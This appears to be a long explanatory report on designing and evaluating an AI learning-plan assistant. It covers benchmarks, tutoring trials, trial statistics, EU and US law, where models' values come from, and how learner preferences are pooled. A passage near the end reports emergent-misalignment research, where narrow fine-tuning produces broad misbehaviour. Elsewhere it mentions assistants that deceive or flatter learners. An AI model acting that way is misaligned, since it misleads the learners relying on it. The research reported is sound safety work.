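*PersonaPath* is a benchmark that applies the same tests to many planners. It contains 2,000 synthetic learners, from primary school to university, and 4,092 concepts from 347 Chinese textbooks. Each learner has a goal and a record of how well they have mastered each unit. The planner picks a concept, a simulator updates the learner's mastery, and this repeats until the learner reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

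A path passes only if it is valid, efficient, and adaptive. A valid path has no missing prerequisites or invented concepts. An efficient path reaches the goal within the allowed number of steps, without long stretches of little progress. An adaptive path suits the learner's background and keeps the difficulty of each concept close to the learner's current mastery. For example, a concept with difficulty 0.7 has a gap of 0.3 for a learner with mastery 0.4. The benchmark averages these gaps over the path, counting concepts that are too easy against the planner as much as ones that are too hard.

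The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, passed all three requirements for 29.5% of learners in basic education and 14.6% in higher education. In basic education, 90.9% of its paths were valid but only 44.3% were adaptive. No model exceeded 44.7% on adaptivity. The benchmark covered ten open models and no proprietary ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

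The experiments that changed what the planner could see are more useful to a builder than the ranking. These are the pass rates for Qwen3-30B-A3B in basic education when it reasoned before each choice:

| Setting | Valid | Adaptive | Efficient | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept at a time, with the mastery record | 70.8% | 44.7% | 59.4% | 27.7% |
| Without the mastery record | 67.8% | 18.6% | 53.0% | 8.5% |
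| Whole path at once | 84.4% | 15.9% | 30.2% | 3.6% |
| With irrelevant textbooks added to the choices | 15.9% | 25.4% | 23.7% | 6.5% |

Planning the whole path at once made it more likely to be valid but much less likely to suit the learner. This is a good reason to treat the statistics learner's twelve-week plan as a draft and revise it every week after a short quiz. The last row suggests filtering the catalogue before the model reads it. Retrieval alone wasn't enough. With a smaller Qwen model, retrieved passages raised validity from 39.7% to 73.8%, but the share of paths that passed all three requirements fell from 3.2% to 2.9%.

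The scores don't directly measure learning, because the simulator sets how quickly each synthetic learner improves. Two educators rated 100 of the synthetic learners as fairly realistic, with average ratings between 4.11 and 4.68 out of 5, the lowest being for the mastery records. Nobody has compared benchmark scores with the progress of real learners. A builder could make a small version of the benchmark with the course's topics and a hundred synthetic learners, and use it to compare versions of the assistant.

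### Blind ratings

Tutors can notice faults that no rule covers, such as a plan that is correct but discouraging. As when collecting preference data, the tutors need to see the learner's record and shouldn't know which system wrote which plan.

Model judges cost less, but they seem to be weakest at judging whether a plan is really adapted to the learner, which is the quality that matters most here. In the audit of PersonalPlan's data set, the model that had screened the plans agreed with the two human checkers in 94% of cases on whether the structure made sense, but in 81% on adaptation, where the model was more lenient. A builder should therefore have tutors check a larger share of the judgements about adaptation than of those about structure.

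Models used as judges may also favour their own work. The two planners that beat PersonalPlan in the comparison of tutoring sessions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also two of the three judges. They may have been better, but the judges should come from model families that aren't being compared. Wen and colleagues did guard against order bias by presenting each pair in both orders and counting a tie when the verdict changed.

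Even careful ratings measure how good a plan looks, which can differ from how well it works. For example, Adak and colleagues cite a tutoring system, Ruffle&Riley, that engaged students more than reading did but produced no significant short-term advantage in learning.

### Trials with students

Developers have few trials that directly measure how much people learn from AI tutoring. Of the 88 studies of AI tutoring that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning, and only one of those tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the other studies had different aims, such as improving a simulated student, so leaving out a measure of learning wasn't necessarily a flaw.

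An experiment with Turkish high-school students is the best argument for taking the assistant away before the test. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly a thousand students in three grades who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Once they lost access, students who had used a plain version called GPT Base did 17% worse than students who had practised without GPT-4. The researchers think students had used GPT-4 as a crutch during practice. The paper first circulated as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

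A second version, GPT Tutor, had safeguards that largely prevented this harm. That is a reason to include safeguards, but it doesn't show that students learn more with the tutor than through ordinary practice.

Other trials have found benefits. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people on four areas of mathematics. Those who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and human tutors' hints wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't establish the equivalence in the title. With three conditions and four subject areas, each combination had only about 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

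*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports an exploratory trial of Google's LearnLM with 165 students in British secondary schools, run on Eedi, an online mathematics platform. The trial randomly assigned each tutoring session to a human tutor or to LearnLM, and also compared interactive tutoring with static, pre-written help. Seventeen expert tutors supervised LearnLM and took responsibility for everything it sent. This supervision was sensible for a new system used by children, but it means the trial tested a model and a tutor working together, so a deployer who removes the tutor can't assume the same result.

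#### Five months in Taipei

The trial closest to a learning-plan assistant tested how to choose what students practise next. Chung, Zhang and colleagues taught Python to students at ten high schools in Taipei (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a serious effort. Half the students, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

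The algorithm estimated how well each student started, how well she could do after solving every problem, and how quickly she improved. A language model supplied some of the evidence by counting her serious attempts and rating her conversations with the chatbot. The algorithm then simulated many sequences of difficulty levels, chose the most promising one, gave her the first problem in that sequence, and estimated again.

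At the end, 770 students took a written exam without any devices. The adaptive group scored 0.150 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.067, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.28), enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The design is strong because the two groups differed only in how the system chose their problems, but the confidence interval includes effects that are probably too small to justify the effort.

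Extra practice may explain most of the gain. Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, but according to The Hechinger Report, the adaptive group spent about an hour on each module and the other group half an hour or less. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to extra time and attempts, though they caution that they didn't randomise engagement. Getting students to practise for twice as long is an achievement in a voluntary course, but it would help the statistics learner much less because she has only five hours.

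The gain was 0.215 standard deviations for beginners and 0.008 for students who already knew some Python. Based on the p-values, the difference between the two groups is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, although beginners plausibly need more guidance.

Chung and colleagues equate the overall gain with six to nine months of schooling, based on typical yearly progress in strong school systems. Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The students were volunteers, many of them highly motivated. The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 who took part, including those who dropped out or appeared to have cheated. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many students they lost. As of The Hechinger Report's article, no peer-reviewed journal had published the study.

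The algorithm learned from records of students' practice, not from anyone's preferences, so the trial supports adapting the sequence to the learner but isn't evidence for fine-tuning on human feedback. Pxplore's small user study doesn't provide that evidence either.

### A trial for the learning-plan assistant

The trial should test whether the tuned assistant beats a good ordinary plan, which matters more to learners than whether it beats the same model with a good prompt. The difference between the tuned and prompted versions is probably small, and detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,300 learners in each group. Blind ratings and running costs are a more practical way to choose between those two.

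Software randomly assigns each learner to the assistant or to a comparison group, which follows a twelve-week plan written by an experienced tutor. The tutor's plan varies only with the learner's weekly hours. Both groups get the same readings, reminders and chatbot for questions, so they differ only in the plan they follow.

The outcome measure is a supervised test that everyone takes without the assistant four weeks after the course. The problems are new to both groups, and the markers don't know who had which plan. The builder invites people who gave up, because a plan could otherwise look good by driving weaker learners away. The builder also records study hours, to see whether any gain comes from using study time better or from studying longer.

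**Sample size.** The number of learners needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to detect, in standard deviations. For the 0.15 found in Taipei, this gives 697. If a test before the course has a correlation of 0.5 with the final one, adjusting for it removes a quarter of the variance and reduces the number to 523. Allowing for a quarter of learners to miss the final test, the builder has to enrol about 1,400 people. This is close to the minimum for a convincing result. If the true effect in Taipei is 0.15, a repeat of that trial would reach significance only about 61% of the time.

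**Stopping rule.** Checking the results five times and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 would raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. The builder should enrol learners in two cohorts and check the scores once, between the two. The trial stops early if the assistant's group is ahead with p below 0.001 or behind with p below 0.05. The threshold for harm is looser because abandoning a good planner by mistake is better than continuing to give people a bad one. Otherwise the trial ends at its planned size, even if the result is just short of significance. A serious incident, such as a plan that tells an anxious learner to study through the night, pauses enrolment immediately.

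A school with 100 learners in each group could expect to detect a difference only if it were about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and a difference that large is unlikely. The school would do better to join other schools in a shared trial, or to run the cheaper tests and monitor the assistant closely after release.

### Releasing it in stages

The Eedi arrangement is a good model for the first stage. Tutors approve or edit every plan before the learner sees it, and the builder records what they change. Once tutors rarely change anything important, the assistant can send plans directly to perhaps 5% of learners, then to everyone. The builder keeps the previous version ready to switch back within minutes.

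After release, the builder needs a threshold for each warning sign. If 1% of plans usually fail a check and the assistant writes 500 a week, about five should fail. Twelve or more would fail by chance only about once in 180 weeks, so the builder should investigate if that happens. Quiz results, abandoned plans and learners' corrections need similar thresholds, with separate figures for beginners and for people with very little time.

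Developers also need to monitor usage. Adak and colleagues cite a study of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, in which long-term access didn't automatically lead to much real tutoring. High usage doesn't prove success, since learners may come back for the flattery.

Developers should run another round of inexpensive tests after every change to the model, the prompt or the catalogue. Some of the test requests should be unrelated to study plans, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves outside its task.

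### What learners can see and change

A learner should be able to open her profile and see each entry with its date and source. If an entry lists "three hours a week" because of one bad week in March, she can correct it before the assistant uses it in another plan. The assistant should also describe her personal weights in words, such as "you usually choose plans with more practice", and let her change them. People can't read a learned vector, so the assistant can only show her its effect by writing one plan with the vector and one without it.

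Estimates of ability need particular care. The Taipei algorithm estimated a ceiling on each student's performance. If the estimate is too low, the student may get easy problems that give her little chance to prove it wrong. Chung and colleagues limited this risk by requiring everyone to complete at least two very hard, two hard and two medium problems in each module. A learning-plan assistant could do the same and let the learner challenge an estimate by taking a quiz.

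When a user resets the assistant, it should delete everything it has learned specifically about her. The builder should explain on the reset page that her past choices may still influence the shared model. The builder can check the reset with another profile swap. After the reset, the assistant's plans for her should differ from its plans for a new user no more than its plans for two new users differ from each other.

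### Legal duties

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 3(b) covers systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer a person's learning, in educational and vocational training institutions at all levels. A college's assistant that marks a quiz and then chooses next week's topics fits this description. One that only schedules topics around the study hours a learner enters probably doesn't, because it doesn't evaluate learning outcomes. The wording also seems to exclude an app that an adult uses independently of any institution, but a builder should get legal advice before relying on that.

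Article 6(3) exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's abilities or behaviour, so an assistant that keeps an estimate of what each learner has mastered is unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

If an assistant is a high-risk system, the company that puts it on the market has to manage risks, control data quality, document and test the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. A school that uses such an assistant has to assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell learners that it is being used on them. A school that builds its own assistant on an open model may have both sets of duties.

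These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include education. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Since February 2025, schools have been barred from using AI to infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, so they couldn't use a planner that detects boredom through a webcam.

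The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right to see and correct their personal data and, in many cases, have it erased, so the profile controls are partly a legal requirement. If an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, a parent must give or authorise that consent until the child is 16. Countries can lower this age to as young as 13.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a service to get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or knows the user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the act, says that disclosing a child's data to another company to train AI needs separate consent. Schools that receive federal education funding also generally need written consent from a parent,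 or from a student who is 18 or over, before they disclose education records. An exception covers contractors who do the school's own work under its control, but it doesn't let them reuse the records for their own purposes. A company that wants to train its next planner on pupils' quiz results and choices should therefore settle the question of consent before collecting them.

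## Whose values end up in the assistant

Every learning plan depends on value judgments, even if nobody discusses them. The statistics learner could use her five hours a week to pursue a better job, prepare for an exam or satisfy her curiosity. If she falls behind, the assistant could keep to her deadline or give her more time to understand the material. Most of the many people who influence these choices have never met her.

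| Source of influence | What it supplies | Possible effect on her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Writers of the pretraining text | An idea of what a course looks like | Probability comes first, as in most textbooks |
| The developer's raters and written rules | A standard for a good answer | The tone is encouraging and cautious |
| The deployer's instructions | The purpose of the product | A college aims at its exam, an app company at weekly use |
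| Experts who chose the examples | A standard for good teaching | Sampling distributions come before regression |
| The model used as a judge | Scores during training | The plan has more quizzes, if the judge's rubric rewards them |
| The learner and other users | Requests, profiles and comparisons | Sessions are short and use data from her job |

These sources also influence one another. For instance, Claude wrote PersonalPlan's example plans, so the planner may have picked up preferences from Claude's raters, whom PersonalPlan's builders didn't choose.

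### What the base model already favours

Developers who build on an open model get its leanings along with its abilities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. The researchers used 54 variations of a prompt asking for the greatest or worst thing ever in one word, and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer.

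On the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, and the top answers were versions of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

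The same split appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assigned to these words after pretraining alone, so it must come from the pretraining text or some other choice at that stage. The difference was surprisingly durable when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data.

The average difference was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and it was measured on one-word answers, which are very different from a twelve-week plan. A builder can check whether it matters for plans by training reward models on two different base models with the same tutors' comparisons, then having both score some plans that stress career progress and some that stress studying with friends. If the reward models consistently rank the plans differently, the tutors aren't the reason for the difference.

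### What the example answers add

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured when a model's answers start to favor one side of an issue. At many points during training, they asked small Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on topics such as immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) had the largest effect on the values the models expressed, often very early in training. Tuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Tuning the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised it by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. Developers use both data sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them opinions. GPT-3.5 tended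 to give neutral answers, so the WildChat model probably learned this tendency from it.

Preference training on popular data sets then changed the answers much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differed in style, not stance. They call the remaining change minimal, which seems to understate it. On climate change, PPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 20 points, and another method, SimPO, by 27.

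The researchers also trained models on pairs of answers that took opposite sides. PPO still moved support on immigration by no more than 2 points. DPO strongly amplified a stance SFT had already made likely, but moved the model only part of the way towards one SFT had made unlikely.

If learning plans work the same way, a tutor who writes a few hundred example plans may influence the assistant's priorities more than the learners who later compare pairs of plans. A model tuned on plans that all drop a topic when someone falls behind will mostly write plans that do the same, so a learner who would rather extend the course will rarely see that option. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered political opinions and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

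### InstructGPT's raters and their instructions

OpenAI was unusually open about the people who trained InstructGPT in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and 19 answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, none were 65 or older, and almost nine in ten had a degree. Raters for an earlier OpenAI project were more likely to be White and American, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), so the mix can change a great deal between projects.

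The contractors' ratings reflected the judgments of OpenAI's researchers as well as their own tastes. OpenAI chose the contractors partly because they agreed with its researchers on which answers were better. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. While collecting the training data, they told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same person might prefer a learning plan with lots of useful detail and one doubtful claim under the training instructions, but reject it under the evaluation instructions.

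Contractors given the same instructions agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had a single judge to save money, so the data often couldn't show where people disagreed.

Ouyang and colleagues also counted OpenAI's customers among the people whose preferences InstructGPT represented, because their requests made up most of the training data. Many of those customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees. The researchers didn't claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences, and they thought no single system could satisfy everyone's preferences. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, which shows that the model hadn't just learned a few individuals' quirks, but retired people or people who speak no English might still disagree.

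### Whose opinions the answers resemble

A year later, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with the American public. Their data set, OpinionQA, has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For a question with N ordered options, the similarity between a model's answers and a group's is

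similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here W is the smallest average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the group's. Suppose a question has four options, and half of a group chooses "a great deal" while the other half chooses "a fair amount". If the model always answers "a great deal", half of its answers have to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the similarity is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83.

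All 60 groups were closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback tuning, scored 0.772 for very conservative Americans and 0.768 for very liberal ones, where a higher score means closer opinions. Text-davinci-003, a later model tuned with human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.711. The tuned model was closer to the liberal group than to the conservative one, but it was further from both than davinci was. This is largely because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while liberals and conservatives disagree among themselves.

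All nine models poorly reflected the views of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that older raters were also missing from OpenAI's survey, but caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated its commercial models. Feedback tuning also doesn't necessarily change a model's leanings, since a tuned model from AI21 Labs resembled the untuned ones.

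All of these models are now obsolete, but newer work has found similar patterns in reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that different reward models consistently favoured the opinions of the same groups, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. Switching to another reward model may therefore not help the groups that the current one scores badly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) suggests that choosing a reward model by its overall quality may not help either.

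### How much people differ

OpinionQA covers only Americans, while *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values; the average importance rating there was 54, with a standard deviation of 26.

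Participants' favourite models varied from place to place. A small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia. Some of this variation is probably chance, because rankings based on 100 randomly chosen people also varied a lot. In the United States, the most popular model would be someone's first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, while random choice would give 25%.

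The researchers also simulated letting different groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the average result for the population was slightly better than with a representative group, but people who weren't white were worse off. A builder who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed this. PRISM's participants were English-speaking online workers, so the study probably understates how much people differ worldwide.

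In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared people and models more directly. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in the local languages. Each person chose among answers to everyday requests. Some answers expressed more traditional values and others more secular ones, and some stressed economic and physical security while others stressed personal autonomy.

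People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, almost all the answers from 21 models were on the secular and autonomous side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. That percentage is rough because each person's score on either scale depends on about seven choices, so part of the variation is noise.

This uniformity limits what a builder can learn from comparisons. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from a model included no traditional answer, or none that stressed security. Standard training methods, including DPO and GRPO, then couldn't learn these preferences. If every plan shown to the statistics learner is for studying alone to get promoted, her choices between them can't show that she wants to study with her sister or just keep her current job.

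A simple change of prompt can widen the range of values in a model's answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that stressed security rose from 30% to 53%. This worked better than sampling ordinary answers from 21 different models.

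### What pooling decides

Even with varied plans and a representative group of learners, somebody has to combine their preferences into one score. Suppose 100 learners rank three plans. Plan A is mostly practice, plan B mixes practice and theory, and plan C is mostly theory.

- 60 learners rank them A, B, C.
- 40 learners rank them B, C, A.

Suppose 100 people each compare every pair of three responses, A, B and C. Sixty prefer A to B, 60 prefer A to C, and all 100 prefer B to C. A wins 60 + 60 = 120 comparisons, B wins 40 + 100 = 140, and C wins 40. A reward model trained on these comparisons ranks B first, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other two.

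Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to this data gives scores of about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The fitted model predicts that 58% of learners will prefer B to A, although 60% of them preferred A to B. More data of the same kind won't correct this, because one score per plan can't reproduce all three results. Accounting for B's unanimous win over C makes the fit less accurate on A against B.

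Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. When a reward model doesn't know who made each choice, it ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a long-established voting rule. They define the Borda count of an answer a as

BC(a) = (1/n) × sum over all n answers b of P(a preferred to b)

where an answer counts as having a 50% chance against itself. For plan B, this gives (0.4 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.63. Plan A gets 0.57 and plan C gets 0.30. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score, and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers. Real preference data never quite meet these conditions, but DPO fits the same formula, so avoiding a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

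A builder can change the winner by adding or removing an unpopular plan, even if nobody's preferences change. Plan C is nobody's first choice, but removing it leaves only A and B to compare, and A then wins.

Learners can also change the result by misreporting what they want. If 21 of the 60 who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's wins fall from 140 to 119, and A comes first with 120. This is probably not a big worry for a small tutoring app, but it could be one if teachers or publishers had a stake in which plan won.

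Both plans are defensible. Most learners prefer A to B, but 40 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. A builder who trains on pooled comparisons has in effect picked the Borda count over majority rule, probably without knowing there was a choice.

Neither rule considers how much a plan matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Applicants from these families would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information makes 80 users worse off by one point each and the other 20 better off by 30 points each. The average gain is 5.2 points, but 80 of the 100 users prefer answers without the information.

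If hidden differences between people affect every answer in much the same way, the ranking matches average benefit. In general, though, no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data, because a choice doesn't show how strong the preference was.

A builder can at least detect that a single score hides a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and calculated how much of the variation came from the answers themselves. With one such model, the share was 89% when raters judged only helpfulness and 77% when they judged only harmlessness, but 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets of judgements without labelling which was which. A similar fall after pooling tutors' and learners' comparisons would suggest that the two groups want different things.

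### What the deployer and the learner can still change

The deployer acts late in the process and can have a large influence. Google trained LearnLM to follow each school's teaching instructions, so one paragraph from the school can change how the model teaches. But deployers have their own interests. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that a deployer might want a model that keeps people on its platform as long as possible, which users may not want. A study app that charges by the month, for example, has some reason to prefer a longer course.

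The user is the last to influence the assistant's values, through her requests and profile. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues tried to steer models by telling them to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, such as Republicans or Jewish Americans. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's. The improvement was often similar for every group, so the models still matched the same groups worst.

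Current models are much better at predicting how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between groups in recent opinion surveys. They predicted the direction correctly for 79% to 83%, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%.

But this is a test of prediction, and a model that can predict what a group thinks may not use that knowledge when it writes a plan. The group's average may also be wrong for the learner, which may be why purely demographic profiles did worse than fuller ones in PRISM-X. The extra agreement that profiles can produce also does not mean that a model has adopted the user's priorities.

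The profile-swap test can measure the learner's influence if the two profiles differ only in whether she cares more about understanding the material or about finishing on time. If she misses a week and both revised plans cram the lost work into the following week, her stated priority had no effect, and something earlier in the process determined the plan.

### Changes outside the task

Fine-tuning a model for one task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025, researchers found that models tuned to write code with security flaws also behaved badly on unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect occurs across model families, sizes and tuning methods, even when the original weights are frozen and only a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is trained.

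The examples' implied purpose seems to matter as much as their content. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad effect disappeared. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests why. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to an untuned model produced misalignment. On this account, narrow training strengthens a character that the model learned in earlier training. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

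Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect also varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before tuning partly predicted where it would appear. A test with only a handful of questions could easily miss it.

These experiments used harmful or incorrect training examples, so they don't show that training on good learning plans would have the same effect. The risk is probably greater if the examples reward deceiving the learner, such as by telling her that a hard topic won't be on the exam so that she keeps going. The builder should test both the original and the tuned model on requests unrelated to study plans, to see what fine-tuning changed. Some of these requests should test ordinary ability, because a model that has only become less capable can also give worse advice.

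## Whose values the assistant should serve

Suppose the statistics learner started her course so she could analyse survey data at work without help. In week six she asks the assistant to drop the problem sets, which are the hardest part of the plan. Her tutor thinks she can't reach her goal without them. The assistant's builder can't determine how it should answer by tracing where its values came from.

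### What a rating expresses

Her request may also end up in the training data. The assistant shows her one plan with problem sets and one without, and she picks the lighter one. The record looks the same whether she wants less work, believes she would learn more from the lighter plan, or would rather keep the problem sets but chose as she did because the screen asked which plan fits better into five hours.

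Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sorts raters' judgements by the reason a builder has to follow them. A rater may be extending the builder's own judgement to cases the builder has no time for, and then the builder can overrule any answer. A rater may be giving evidence about a fact, or about what some community thinks, and it would be irrational to ignore good evidence. Or a rater may have authority, so that the answer counts because of who gave it, even if no independent standard makes it correct. For learning plans, each role calls for a different question:

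| What the judgement is | A question that asks for it | Who should answer | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the builder's standard | "Which plan follows our course guide better?" | People trained on the guide | Somebody misread the guide |
| A belief about teaching | "Given what you know, which plan teaches regression better?" | Experienced tutors | At least one tutor is mistaken |
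| Evidence of what a group wants | "Which plan would most learners here prefer?" | A representative sample | The group has varied tastes |
| The learner's own decision | "Which plan do you want to follow?" | The learner | Nothing that needs correcting |

The last row goes beyond Coyne, who thinks raters have authority only as a random or representative group whose verdict the developer has agreed to accept. The learner has a claim over her own plan because it is her time and her course, but that claim does not extend to the shared weights. Her choice is only weak evidence of what other people might want when training applies it to their plans.

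Builders often mix these roles. OpenAI generally turned away applicants for the InstructGPT project who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if raters are meant to extend the researchers' judgement. But its instructions also told raters to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, without saying by whose standard. Coyne suspects that such vagueness partly explains why raters so often disagree, though he doesn't test this. He also warns that companies that claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control appear to share responsibility that is still theirs. He recommends collecting a separate judgement for each quality. This takes more work, and somebody still has to decide how much each quality counts.

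Even a sincere rating may not show what the rater wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that raters usually judge how good an answer is of its kind, for example by how well it follows an instruction. The learner could think a plan excellent for someone with more free time but not want to follow it.

### Whether her preferences make something good for her

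Suppose she really does want to drop the problem sets. Desire theorists of wellbeing think her life goes better to the extent that she gets what she wants. Hedonists think only pleasant and unpleasant experiences count. Objective-list theorists think things like knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want them.

If hedonists or objective-list theorists are right, her preference is only evidence of what is good for her. It may be the best evidence available, since she knows her own life, but a builder can weigh it against a quiz score and discount it where people tend to misjudge, as the Harvard physics students did when they felt they had learned more from lectures. If her preferences make things good for her, the builder has less room to discount them, because no test can show that she is wrong to care more about her evenings than about statistics, even if a quiz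 shows that she has misjudged how much she learned.

The simplest desire theory has the awkward consequence that an assistant could satisfy all of a user's desires by talking her out of wanting to understand statistics and then giving her a plan with nothing difficult in it. Many defenders of the theory therefore count only the desires she would have if she were well informed, or those that didn't come from manipulation. This is more plausible, but it makes what she says on a particular day only evidence of the desires that count.

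Wellbeing also isn't the only consideration. A patient can refuse an operation that would help her, and her doctor has to accept that. In the same way, the learner may be entitled to drop the problem sets even if she will be worse off.

### What she wants now, and what she would want if she knew more

The simplest policy is for the assistant to do what she asks. She will be the one spending the five hours, and she knows how tired she is after work. The policy also protects her from everyone who claims to know better, including the company that sells the course. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise preference-based alignment. But they accept that a single score learned from preferences can work in narrow settings such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, because people there are usually willing to trade one value against another.

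But the learner's present preferences conflict. She wants to drop the problem sets but still wants to analyse the survey data. Training on her ratings would favour the wish she expresses every week over the one she stated once, at the start. A defender could reply that the assistant only has to point out the conflict and accept her answer. That works if she understands what the problem sets are for, but she may not in week six.

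The assistant could instead serve the preferences the learner would have if she knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. Telling a hiker that the bridge ahead has collapsed doesn't frustrate his wishes, because he wanted to reach the other side. Similarly, if the learner believes she can master sampling distributions by reading, the assistant could show her a problem that reading hasn't prepared her for. Researchers have tried to infer such preferences by modelling what a person would choose with more accurate beliefs.

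Nobody can observe an informed preference, so a builder who is sure that any sensible learner would keep the problem sets can attribute that preference to her and ignore what she says. It is safer for the assistant to use informed preferences only to decide what to tell her. It gives her the facts most likely to change her mind, then accepts her answer, even if it predicted a different one. This prevents the worst abuses, but it can't help with facts she can't appreciate until she knows more statistics.

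### What is good for her

If an assistant exists to help people, it seems that it should care about their wellbeing as well as what they want. That concern directly explains why the assistant shouldn't flatter the learner or stretch a twelve-week course over a year of subscription payments, even if she would happily accept both.

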